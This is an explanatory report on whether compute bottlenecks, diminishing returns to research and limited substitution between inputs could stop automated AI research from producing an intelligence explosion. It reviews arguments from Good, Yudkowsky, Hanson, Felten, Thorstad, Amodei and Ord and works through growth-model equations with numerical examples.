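# Whether economic bottlenecks would prevent an AI-driven intelligence explosion

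## What an intelligence explosion is and how economists describe its limits

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" to mean a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The acceleration could come from more and better computer chips (hardware) or from better algorithms, data and code (software). Chip factories and data centres take years to build, but a developer can use an improved program in the next round of research almost immediately. Much of the debate is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates sharply while the stock of chips stays the same.

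Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that the best can finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. In 2023, the best systems could only finish tasks that take people a few seconds. OpenAI's GPT-6 model still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete.

### Good's argument

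The term "intelligence explosion" goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

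Economists dispute the word "unquestionably". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage and replies that the explosion may not follow, either because new ideas become harder to find or because a scarce input holds up the process.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good's argument tacitly relies on repetition: one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. But repetition can produce very little improvement. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor builds one 5 per cent better again, and each later gain is half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good supposed, but the series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. An explosion needs gains that are sustained from one round to the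 next, or rounds that get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

Good only guessed at the size of the gains. He thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. His machine could also improve itself "by acquiring new equipment", so he was not arguing that an explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips.

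### Three questions

Three years earlier, Good (1962) had used much the same reasoning in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* to reach a different conclusion. He argued that if people built a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educated it, and asked it to design a larger and more economical machine, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". Medicine would make giant strides every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. An associate editor of the volume added a bracketed note objecting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

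That objection does not apply to the claim about machines designing machines. AI could improve very quickly and still be unable to solve a hard problem in medicine. So it helps to ask separately whether AI progress accelerates, whether technology outside AI accelerates, and whether economic growth accelerates.

Faster AI progress need not speed up other technology. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI that outperforms people across the board might not speed up other fields much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and regulators must give approval. Cunningham and colleagues add that the feedback loop needs only abilities that help improve algorithms. These "narrow" abilities could improve quickly while the "broad" abilities that matter to the rest of the economy lag behind. Progress would probably be fastest where a computer can easily check the answer, as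 in software, mathematics and games, and slower in messier work. Cunningham and colleagues do not treat the gap as permanent, since a narrow system might, for instance, discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help everywhere.

Faster technological progress does not necessarily bring much faster economic growth either. An AI system might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but somebody still has to manufacture it, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time. Also, an invention that doubles the output of an industry that makes up 2 per cent of the economy gives a one-time increase of about 2 per cent in total output. For growth to accelerate, large gains have to keep occurring across much of the economy.

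Economic growth could accelerate even without an intelligence explosion. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who argue that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate on its own, since machines could then make more machines. Higher output, or simply higher revenue at an AI company, in turn speeds up AI research by paying for more chips.

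Economists have set various thresholds for an economic explosion. Cunningham's survey includes William Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent growth a year and Tom Davidson's of 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the world economy would double about every two years and eight months. The economist Robin Hanson estimated in 2008 that it was doubling roughly every 15 years.

### Recursive self-improvement

Many writers call the loop in which AI helps build better AI "recursive self-improvement", but they mean very different things by it. A note from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorts the definitions by how strict they are. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the phrase to any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, of the AI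 company Anthropic, mean an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. According to Cunningham, Clark has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI only produces a compounding speedup in the laboratories' productivity.

Recursive self-improvement, in the loosest sense, has been under way for years. Even in the strictest sense, it could happen without an explosion, because each round of improvement could yield less than the last even with full automation. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, chips and all other outside inputs stopped growing.

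Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a stricter sense, to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. A curve that goes to infinity can still describe real progress well for a time before reaching a limit, much as exponential growth describes the early spread of an animal population. Proving that infinite growth is impossible therefore doesn't rule out several years of progress happening in one.

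### Production functions and substitution

Economists describe limits on output with a production function, a rule that gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. In a University of Puget Sound textbook's example with fixed capital, one worker produces 10 units, two produce 18, three produce 24 and four produce 26, so the marginal products of the four workers are 10, 8, 6 and 2. The same measure applied to intelligence instead of workers is what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the marginal returns to intelligence in a 2024 essay.

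How quickly a marginal product falls depends on how well one input can replace another. Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced independently in the early 1930s. Hicks intended it to measure how easily one input can replace the rest, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. σ is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that accompanies a 1 per cent change in the ratio of their marginal products.

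A firm that minimises its costs buys inputs in amounts that make their marginal products proportional to their prices, so σ also describes how it responds when prices change. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, the firm increases its computing power per researcher by about σ per cent. That is about 2 per cent if σ is 2, but only about 0.5 per cent if σ is 0.5, because the firm then needs the two inputs in something close to fixed proportions.

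Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this idea to AI research. They consider two inputs. One is research labour, L, which either people or AI systems can supply. The other is experiment compute, C, the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. The two combine into research effort, F, through a formula in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

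F = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the expression is undefined, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is the Cobb–Douglas function, F = C^a × L^(1 − a).

Suppose AI systems multiply research labour by ten while compute stays fixed. C, L and F all start at 1, and the inputs have equal weight, so a is 0.5. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. If σ is 1, effort rises to the square root of 10, or about 3.2. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3.

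| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Upper limit as labour grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

When σ is 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour produces most of the gain that adding labour alone can ever produce. A second tenfold increase raises effort only from 1.8 to 1.98. Doubling compute instead, with labour still at 10, would raise it from 1.8 to 3.3. Compute has become a bottleneck, an input that limits the total however much the others grow.

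A value of σ below 1 guarantees a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. At σ = 0.8, with the same equal weights, it is sixteen times the starting level of research effort. The ceiling also depends on the weights. At σ = 0.5 it is 1/a, where a is the weight on compute, so it is 4 if a is one quarter and only 1.33 if a is three quarters. The value of σ might also change when labour expands far beyond any mix that a laboratory has tried. Treating it as constant is an assumption that keeps the algebra manageable.

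### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The formula measures research effort, but progress also depends on how much a given amount of effort achieves, which may fall as a technology advances and researchers use up the easier ideas. Suppose each doubling in the quality of algorithms doubles the effort needed for a further 1 per cent improvement. If labour stays at ten times its old level and σ is 2, progress at first runs 4.3 times as fast as before. This falls to 2.2 times after the algorithms have doubled in quality and 1.1 times after another doubling, because the same effort achieves less. If σ is 0.5, progress at first runs only 1.8 times as fast, because compute is scarce, and a single doubling in quality brings it down to 0.9 times its original rate, slower than before the extra labour arrived.

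Both obstacles apply in that last case, but only the bottleneck depends on inputs growing unevenly. If labour and compute both rise tenfold, research effort rises tenfold at any value of σ, and the bottleneck disappears. Diminishing returns remain, because later ideas still take more research effort to find than earlier ones did.

The term "diminishing returns" can mislead because it has more than one meaning. Textbooks apply "diminishing marginal returns" to the pattern in the Puget Sound example, where the number of workers grows but the capital does not. As HET Website explains, Robinson observed in 1933 that this amounts to a limit on how far one input can replace another. When that limit is severe, with σ below 1, the textbook phrase describes a bottleneck. In the debate over AI, "diminishing returns" more often refers to new ideas becoming harder to find. Chan and colleagues also include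 the waste when many researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts.

Diminishing returns alone do not imply a slowdown. In the example, labour stayed at ten times its old level, but better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers. If an improvement takes twice the effort of the previous one and research effort has meanwhile quadrupled, it arrives in half the time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that technological progress in general can accelerate in calendar time even as each further improvement takes more work. In the basic model of automated AI research, progress accelerates when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

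A compute bottleneck is harder to escape in this way, because additional AI researchers cannot raise research effort above the ceiling compute sets, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, algorithms can improve explosively only if proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms advance, which they consider fairly implausible. But their result concerns growth that escalates without bound. A ceiling of sixteen times today's research effort would rule that out, yet it might still allow several years of progress in a single year, depending on how fast ideas get harder to find.

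A laboratory that faces diminishing returns can keep progressing by adding research effort of every kind, but one that faces a compute bottleneck has to buy chips or learn more from smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that careful experimental design might let labour replace some compute, which would mean that σ is higher than sceptics suppose.

Besides compute, Chan and colleagues name training data, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and time as possible scarce inputs. Nobody can buy more time. A training run for a leading model can take three months or longer, and a larger staff of AI researchers would still have to wait for the results unless they found a way to shorten the run.

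## The argument that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns

AI researchers would still need time and several other things, however clever they were. Amodei tries to list the others in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He treats intelligence as a factor of production that can run into bottlenecks, just as an air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking, for any task, how much being smarter helps and on what timescale.

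The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems across many fields, and sets aside the dispute over whether this ability is a single thing. He doubts that such a system would transform the world within days, because it would still have to build hardware and run biological experiments. He finds it equally implausible that it would add very little.

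### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow no matter how intelligent the scientist is, and many experiments must be run in sequence because each builds on the last. Another is that data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

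Some systems are also intrinsically hard to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. People also impose constraints through laws, rules for clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Finally, physical laws set limits such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

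Physical laws are the only absolute limits, and Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the others, given time. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or make clinical trials cheaper or less necessary. So he expects other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time.

He still thinks returns to intelligence are high for a small number of discoveries in biology, perhaps one a year, that drive more than half of the field's progress. His reasons would also serve as a rough test of whether returns are high in other fields. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to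 realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects have often been small and poorly funded. And many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

In a footnote, Amodei says he thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that the effect will be "smaller than you might imagine" because of decreasing marginal returns to intelligence. He also predicts that AI will keep getting smarter quickly, and that other factors will eventually limit what this achieves. This is a reason to expect slower progress outside AI, but he gives no reason there why AI itself should stop improving quickly. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* similarly complained that Amodei seems to assume 5 to 10 years of AI slightly smarter than the smartest humans, without arguing that progress would stop there.

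### Yudkowsky's case for large returns, and Hanson's reply

The older debate was about this step. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI system would gain by using its abilities to make itself larger, faster or better designed. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and compared it with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

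In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because some neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time.

Yudkowsky first states the case for a k below 1. Most search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain, so an amount of work w produces an improvement of only log(w). Reinvesting that improvement raises it to log(w + log(w)). If w is a million and the logarithms are to base 10, the improvement rises from 6 to about 6.000003, so the process stops almost at once.

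His own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans. Later gains did not take ever longer.
2. Nor did they need exponentially more brain. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'.
3. So minds did not become steeply harder to improve over this range, even for a process as blind as natural selection.
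4. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, whereas an AI system that improved itself would also get better at making improvements.
5. Such a system would therefore climb the same curve faster and faster.

He also argues from energy use. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a better neural design let the brain do the same work with less energy, evolution could have led to smaller brains that used less. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it required.

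Natural selection may have come to favour intelligence more strongly over time, so equal periods of evolution may have involved unequal selection pressure. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that the fossil record would then fit only linear returns. He rules out steeply diminishing returns because a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. If each successive mutation had helped much less than the last, human evolution would have stalled.

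The argument is weaker in the step from its fourth premise to its conclusion, which assumes that a system that is better at solving problems is also correspondingly better at designing minds. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and supports it with the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that Chalmers has picked a single moment at the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers. The fossil record can suggest how hard minds are to improve, but it cannot support the proportionality thesis, because natural selection is not an intelligent designer.

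Yudkowsky's main opponent was Robin Hanson, who imagined an economy of software copies of human brains. Anyone with capital could add skilled workers almost immediately, and Hanson predicted that the world economy would then double in somewhere between a month and a year. No single AI system would matter much in such an economy. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had counted only the number of minds and ignored the gains from larger, faster or better-designed ones. He pointed out that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work.

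Hanson replied to a draft of Yudkowsky's paper that a modeler can leave a factor out of a formal model without thinking it negligible, and that nearly every model has to omit something important. He also distrusted new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases, and preferred to extend growth curves that economists had measured. Yudkowsky answered that those curves came from a world in which human brains stayed the same, so they would stop holding once minds could be improved. Neither expected diminishing returns to prevent a large acceleration. Even at the slow end of Hanson's range, the economy would grow by 100 per cent a year, far above the thresholds that Nordhaus and Davidson set for an economic explosion.

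### The argument from chess

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) and the post before it that diminishing returns might prevent an intelligence explosion. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, but the programs' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, rose roughly linearly, by about 50 points a year. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should take about 64 per cent of the points from their games.

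Felten then supposes that designing machines is like playing chess, so that a machine's skill as a designer, and therefore its rate of improvement, is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. If intelligence rises a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, the rate only doubles. Over a time T, intelligence grows roughly as T × log(T), which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten finds this model of machine design very plausible but does not claim to know that it is right. He thinks the possibility is enough to cast doubt on Good's "unquestionably" and to put the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion.

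The chess record is weak evidence that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. It shows how much programs gained from faster computers and human programming. No program used its skill at chess to write a better chess program, so the record contains no feedback loop. Better software also let programs play better on less hardware. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3. The later program used about a fifth as many operations per second and had a rating about 500 points higher, enough to expect roughly 95 per cent of the points against Deep Blue.

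### In what unit?

Some of Felten's readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential improvement in the quality of play. Felten described an alternative scale, "ExpElo", that predicts the same results as Elo, but from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year doubles its odds against a fixed opponent about every two years and five months. He still preferred Elo, because chess officials had chosen it long before the argument about AI and had spaced their classes of players evenly along it. Another reader answered that players can only be ranked, so any number is arbitrary. Felten granted this was arguably right for chess, but said other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images.

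The choice of scale can reverse Felten's conclusion. In his argument, intelligence I grows at the rate log(I), which makes its growth barely faster than linear. If we measure the same machine on the exponential scale J = e^I, J grows at the rate J × log(log(J)), which is faster than exponential. Growth now looks explosive, although the machine reaches every level of skill on the same day under both scales.

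Measures of today's AI have the same defect. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares two popular graphs. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from about 50 tests into one number, has risen roughly in a straight line. METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate, has risen exponentially. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same graph with different axes. On METR's tasks, each extra six percentage points in the score corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

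Lewis finds it odd to treat time horizons as a direct measure of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719. By that measure, one new version added more capability than all previous AI development. He suggests that the exponential trend comes from people, who need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. But he does not think the straight line on the Epoch index is any truer, because the spacing of that index's scale depends on a statistical assumption, and a different assumption would fit the scores about as well.

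One solution is to measure something people care about for its own sake. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones, or data on how much people use AI and what they would pay for it. Lewis also regards economic measures as the least bad. But milestones can mislead in another way. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, a self-improving AI gains a huge advantage over humans before it works out how to predict protein structures. AlphaFold, a specialised program, made a breakthrough on that problem without any intelligence explosion, and its creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

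Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion avoids part of the difficulty because it measures progress in years. If AI reaches in six months an ability that it would otherwise have reached in five years, it has compressed five years of progress into six months, however ability is measured. It is still hard to estimate how long AI would otherwise have taken.

### Thorstad's grounds for doubt

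Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gives five reasons to doubt that AI will improve itself explosively. He argues against the claim that growth in machine intelligence will keep accelerating until machines surpass people by several orders of magnitude. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, multiplies a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

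Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict growth like Bostrom's curve. He says their claim needs extraordinary evidence because few things have ever grown that way for long. This is a good reason to doubt the curve, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will make several years of progress in one.

Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty. But he concedes that this difficulty may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge.

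His third reason is bottlenecks. If one tenth of a process cannot speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even if the rest speeds up without limit. A tenfold speedup would still let a laboratory do ten years of work in one.

Fourth, physical constraints make chips harder to improve. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, dense circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But a software intelligence explosion would not need better chips.

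Thorstad's last reason resembles Felten's. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He invites his opponents to name a measure that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is one, but given Lewis's objection to it, naming it settles little. Thorstad's examples also do not show how much a more capable researcher adds to research, because they concern only the effect of computing power on performance.

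### Why falling returns do not rule out acceleration

Better algorithms would make AI researchers more numerous as well as cleverer. Suppose a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms. Each doubling lets it run twice as many AI researchers, who get only 1.41 times as much done because they duplicate some of each other's work. Each doubling also makes the researchers cleverer, which raises their output by 20 per cent the first time, 10 per cent the second and 5 per cent the third. How long each further doubling takes then depends on how much harder it is than the one before.

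| Doubling | Extra output from cleverer researchers | Months, if each doubling needs 1.4 times the effort of the last | Months, if each needs 1.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 20% | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Third | 10% | 8.9 | 14.7 |
| Fourth | 5% | 8.4 | 17.9 |

Marginal returns to intelligence fall equally fast in both cases, but progress accelerates in one and slows in the other. The example assumes that the researchers never run into the compute bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe.

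Faster researchers may be worth more than additional ones, because some work has to be done in sequence and a faster worker finishes it sooner. Yudkowsky cites the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He imagines minds that run a million times faster than ours and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Such minds would spend nearly all their time waiting for experimental results, so the value of their speed would depend on how long experiments take.

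That wait is often shorter in software research than in medicine. A drug trial needs patients, their consent, a regulator's approval and enough time for the drug to work or fail. A laboratory mainly needs computers to test a new training method, and it can try many ideas on small models before committing to a full training run. Most of the delays Amodei describes in biology therefore do not apply to AI research. But his list omits the laboratory's computing power, the scarce input that matters most to a software intelligence explosion.

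Amodei's approach shows that even unlimited intelligence would not make every task fast. If a task needs a year-long experiment that nobody can find a way around, the task takes at least a year. How much intelligence helps has to be worked out task by task, and the answer for the first month may differ from the answer for the first decade.

Applying this to AI research requires numbers that Amodei does not give. A laboratory could measure the value of extra intelligence fairly directly by giving a stronger and a weaker model the same research problems, number of copies and computing budget. It would also need to know how much harder each improvement is than the last, and how far better-designed experiments can make up for a shortage of chips. It is hardest to measure how quickly AI would find ways around the remaining limits, because nobody can know how long a workaround will take to find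 until someone has found it.

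## The mathematics of AI that improves AI

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for a different problem. In earlier growth models, technology grew at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, so growth should have sped up as populations grew. Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. He added in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) that US income per person grew at a steady 1.8 per cent a year for 125 years, even though the share of workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993.

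The 1995 equation was:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, because some of them discover the same things. Jones therefore assumed that λ is above 0 and no higher than 1.

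The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve. β can be positive even when old discoveries help with new ones. If β is 0.5, for example, the same number of researchers add more to A each year as technology advances, but each year's addition is a smaller percentage of A.

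With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate keeps falling. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, concludes that exponential growth cannot last in this model unless the population grows. The growth rate holds steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers doubles every 20 years, technology doubles every 40 years. Cunningham and colleagues use the same relation to work out r from historical growth rates.

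### Letting AI supply the researchers

Now let A stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research. If better algorithms let each AI researcher run on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. L is then proportional to A, so L = kA for some constant k. Ord traces this step back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999, who applied it to AI that designs faster chips. The rest is algebra:

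1. Replacing L with kA gives dA/dt = δ × k^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β).
2. Collecting the constants into c and adding the exponents gives dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β).
3. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if r is above 1. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

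Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month, when two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, there are two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, twice as many as the first, they also need two months, and progress continues at the same pace. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down.

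A laboratory might use its more efficient training methods to build a smarter model instead of running more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that a smarter model also raises the effective number of researchers in proportion to A, though they concede that this is questionable. They also assume that no tasks are left to humans and that data and computing power for experiments never run short.

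### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of statistical estimates for three fields of AI research. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. The growth rate then rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Progress is ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take about 17 months.

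Suppose instead that λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that r is 0.8. Each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last (a factor of 2^0.2), and nine doublings take about 75 months.

| Software efficiency, compared with the start | Months if λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 | Months if λ = β | Months if λ = 0.8 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 times | 10.6 | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| 64 times | 15.2 | 27 | 39.3 |
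| 512 times | 17.3 | 40.5 | 75.1 |

The cases look similar for most of the first year. After two doublings, the fastest and slowest still differ by less than two months, so even a laboratory that measured its own progress carefully might struggle to tell which case it was in.

A λ of 1.40 needs explaining, because Jones ruled out anything above 1. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is possible, since researchers use each other's results, and Ord considers a case in which each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. But mismeasurement seems at least as likely. Computing power grew quickly over the same years as the research workforce, so a calculation that omits it may include gains from extra chips in the estimated effect of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias r upward. The estimates also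 measure the workforce by counting people who published papers. If people in neighbouring fields contributed too, and their numbers grew faster, then research effort grew faster than the count and the estimate of λ is too high.

The effect of a lower λ depends on whether β is lower too. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, the historical record is only enough to estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 1 with a β of 0.72 would fit a steady record just as well as 1.40 with 1.01. With the lower values, progress would still accelerate, but it would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.36, it would take about 44 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ falls to 1 while β stays at 1.01, however, r is 0.99 and progress does not accelerate.

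### The jump at the start

Both cases begin at today's pace, although a laboratory that had just automated its research would suddenly have far more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that it would have 20 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. They start from OpenAI's inference compute, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. They divide that by 500,000, the average number of tokens that models produced on one set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, about one working day. Allowing for an error of a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million researchers.

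This assumes that AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's inference compute, including what its customers use. Forethought points out that the first systems to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people. But they would need less time as efficiency improved. Chan and colleagues calculate that, even at the current pace of improvement, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

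The basic equation doesn't reliably predict how much such a jump in L would speed up progress. A thousandfold increase makes progress about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and almost 16,000 times as fast if λ is 1.40. In the second case, a doubling that used to take 4.5 months takes 12 minutes, which is too short for any laboratory to train and test anything. Forethought instead roughly guesses that the doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two.

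Even a jump of that size could matter more than r for the first year. Forethought works through a case in which the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, so later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet software becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months, a gain that would take about two and a half years at a steady doubling every six months. Software could therefore make years' worth of progress in under a year even with r below 1, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration.

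### Growth without a vertical asymptote

In the first worked case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 19 months. On a graph, A rises without limit as it approaches a vertical line at 19 months, called a vertical asymptote. Ord calls this kind of growth singular.

Ord writes the basic equation as dA/dt = k × A^r, using r for a different quantity. This report calls his exponent p, which equals 1 + λ − β. Both r and p exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.36, r is 1.39 and p is 1.14.

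With this equation, growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power of A and does not hold in general. Suppose there are A researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log(A), because a bigger community is slightly more productive per head. Then dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A). Each doubling still takes less time than the last, but the times shrink only roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time, although it eventually outgrows every exponential.

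Ord admits that few equations behave like this, and that a little duplication or extra difficulty could easily change the result. The possibility matters much more once the model includes the time each loop takes. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, each step may last months, because someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one.

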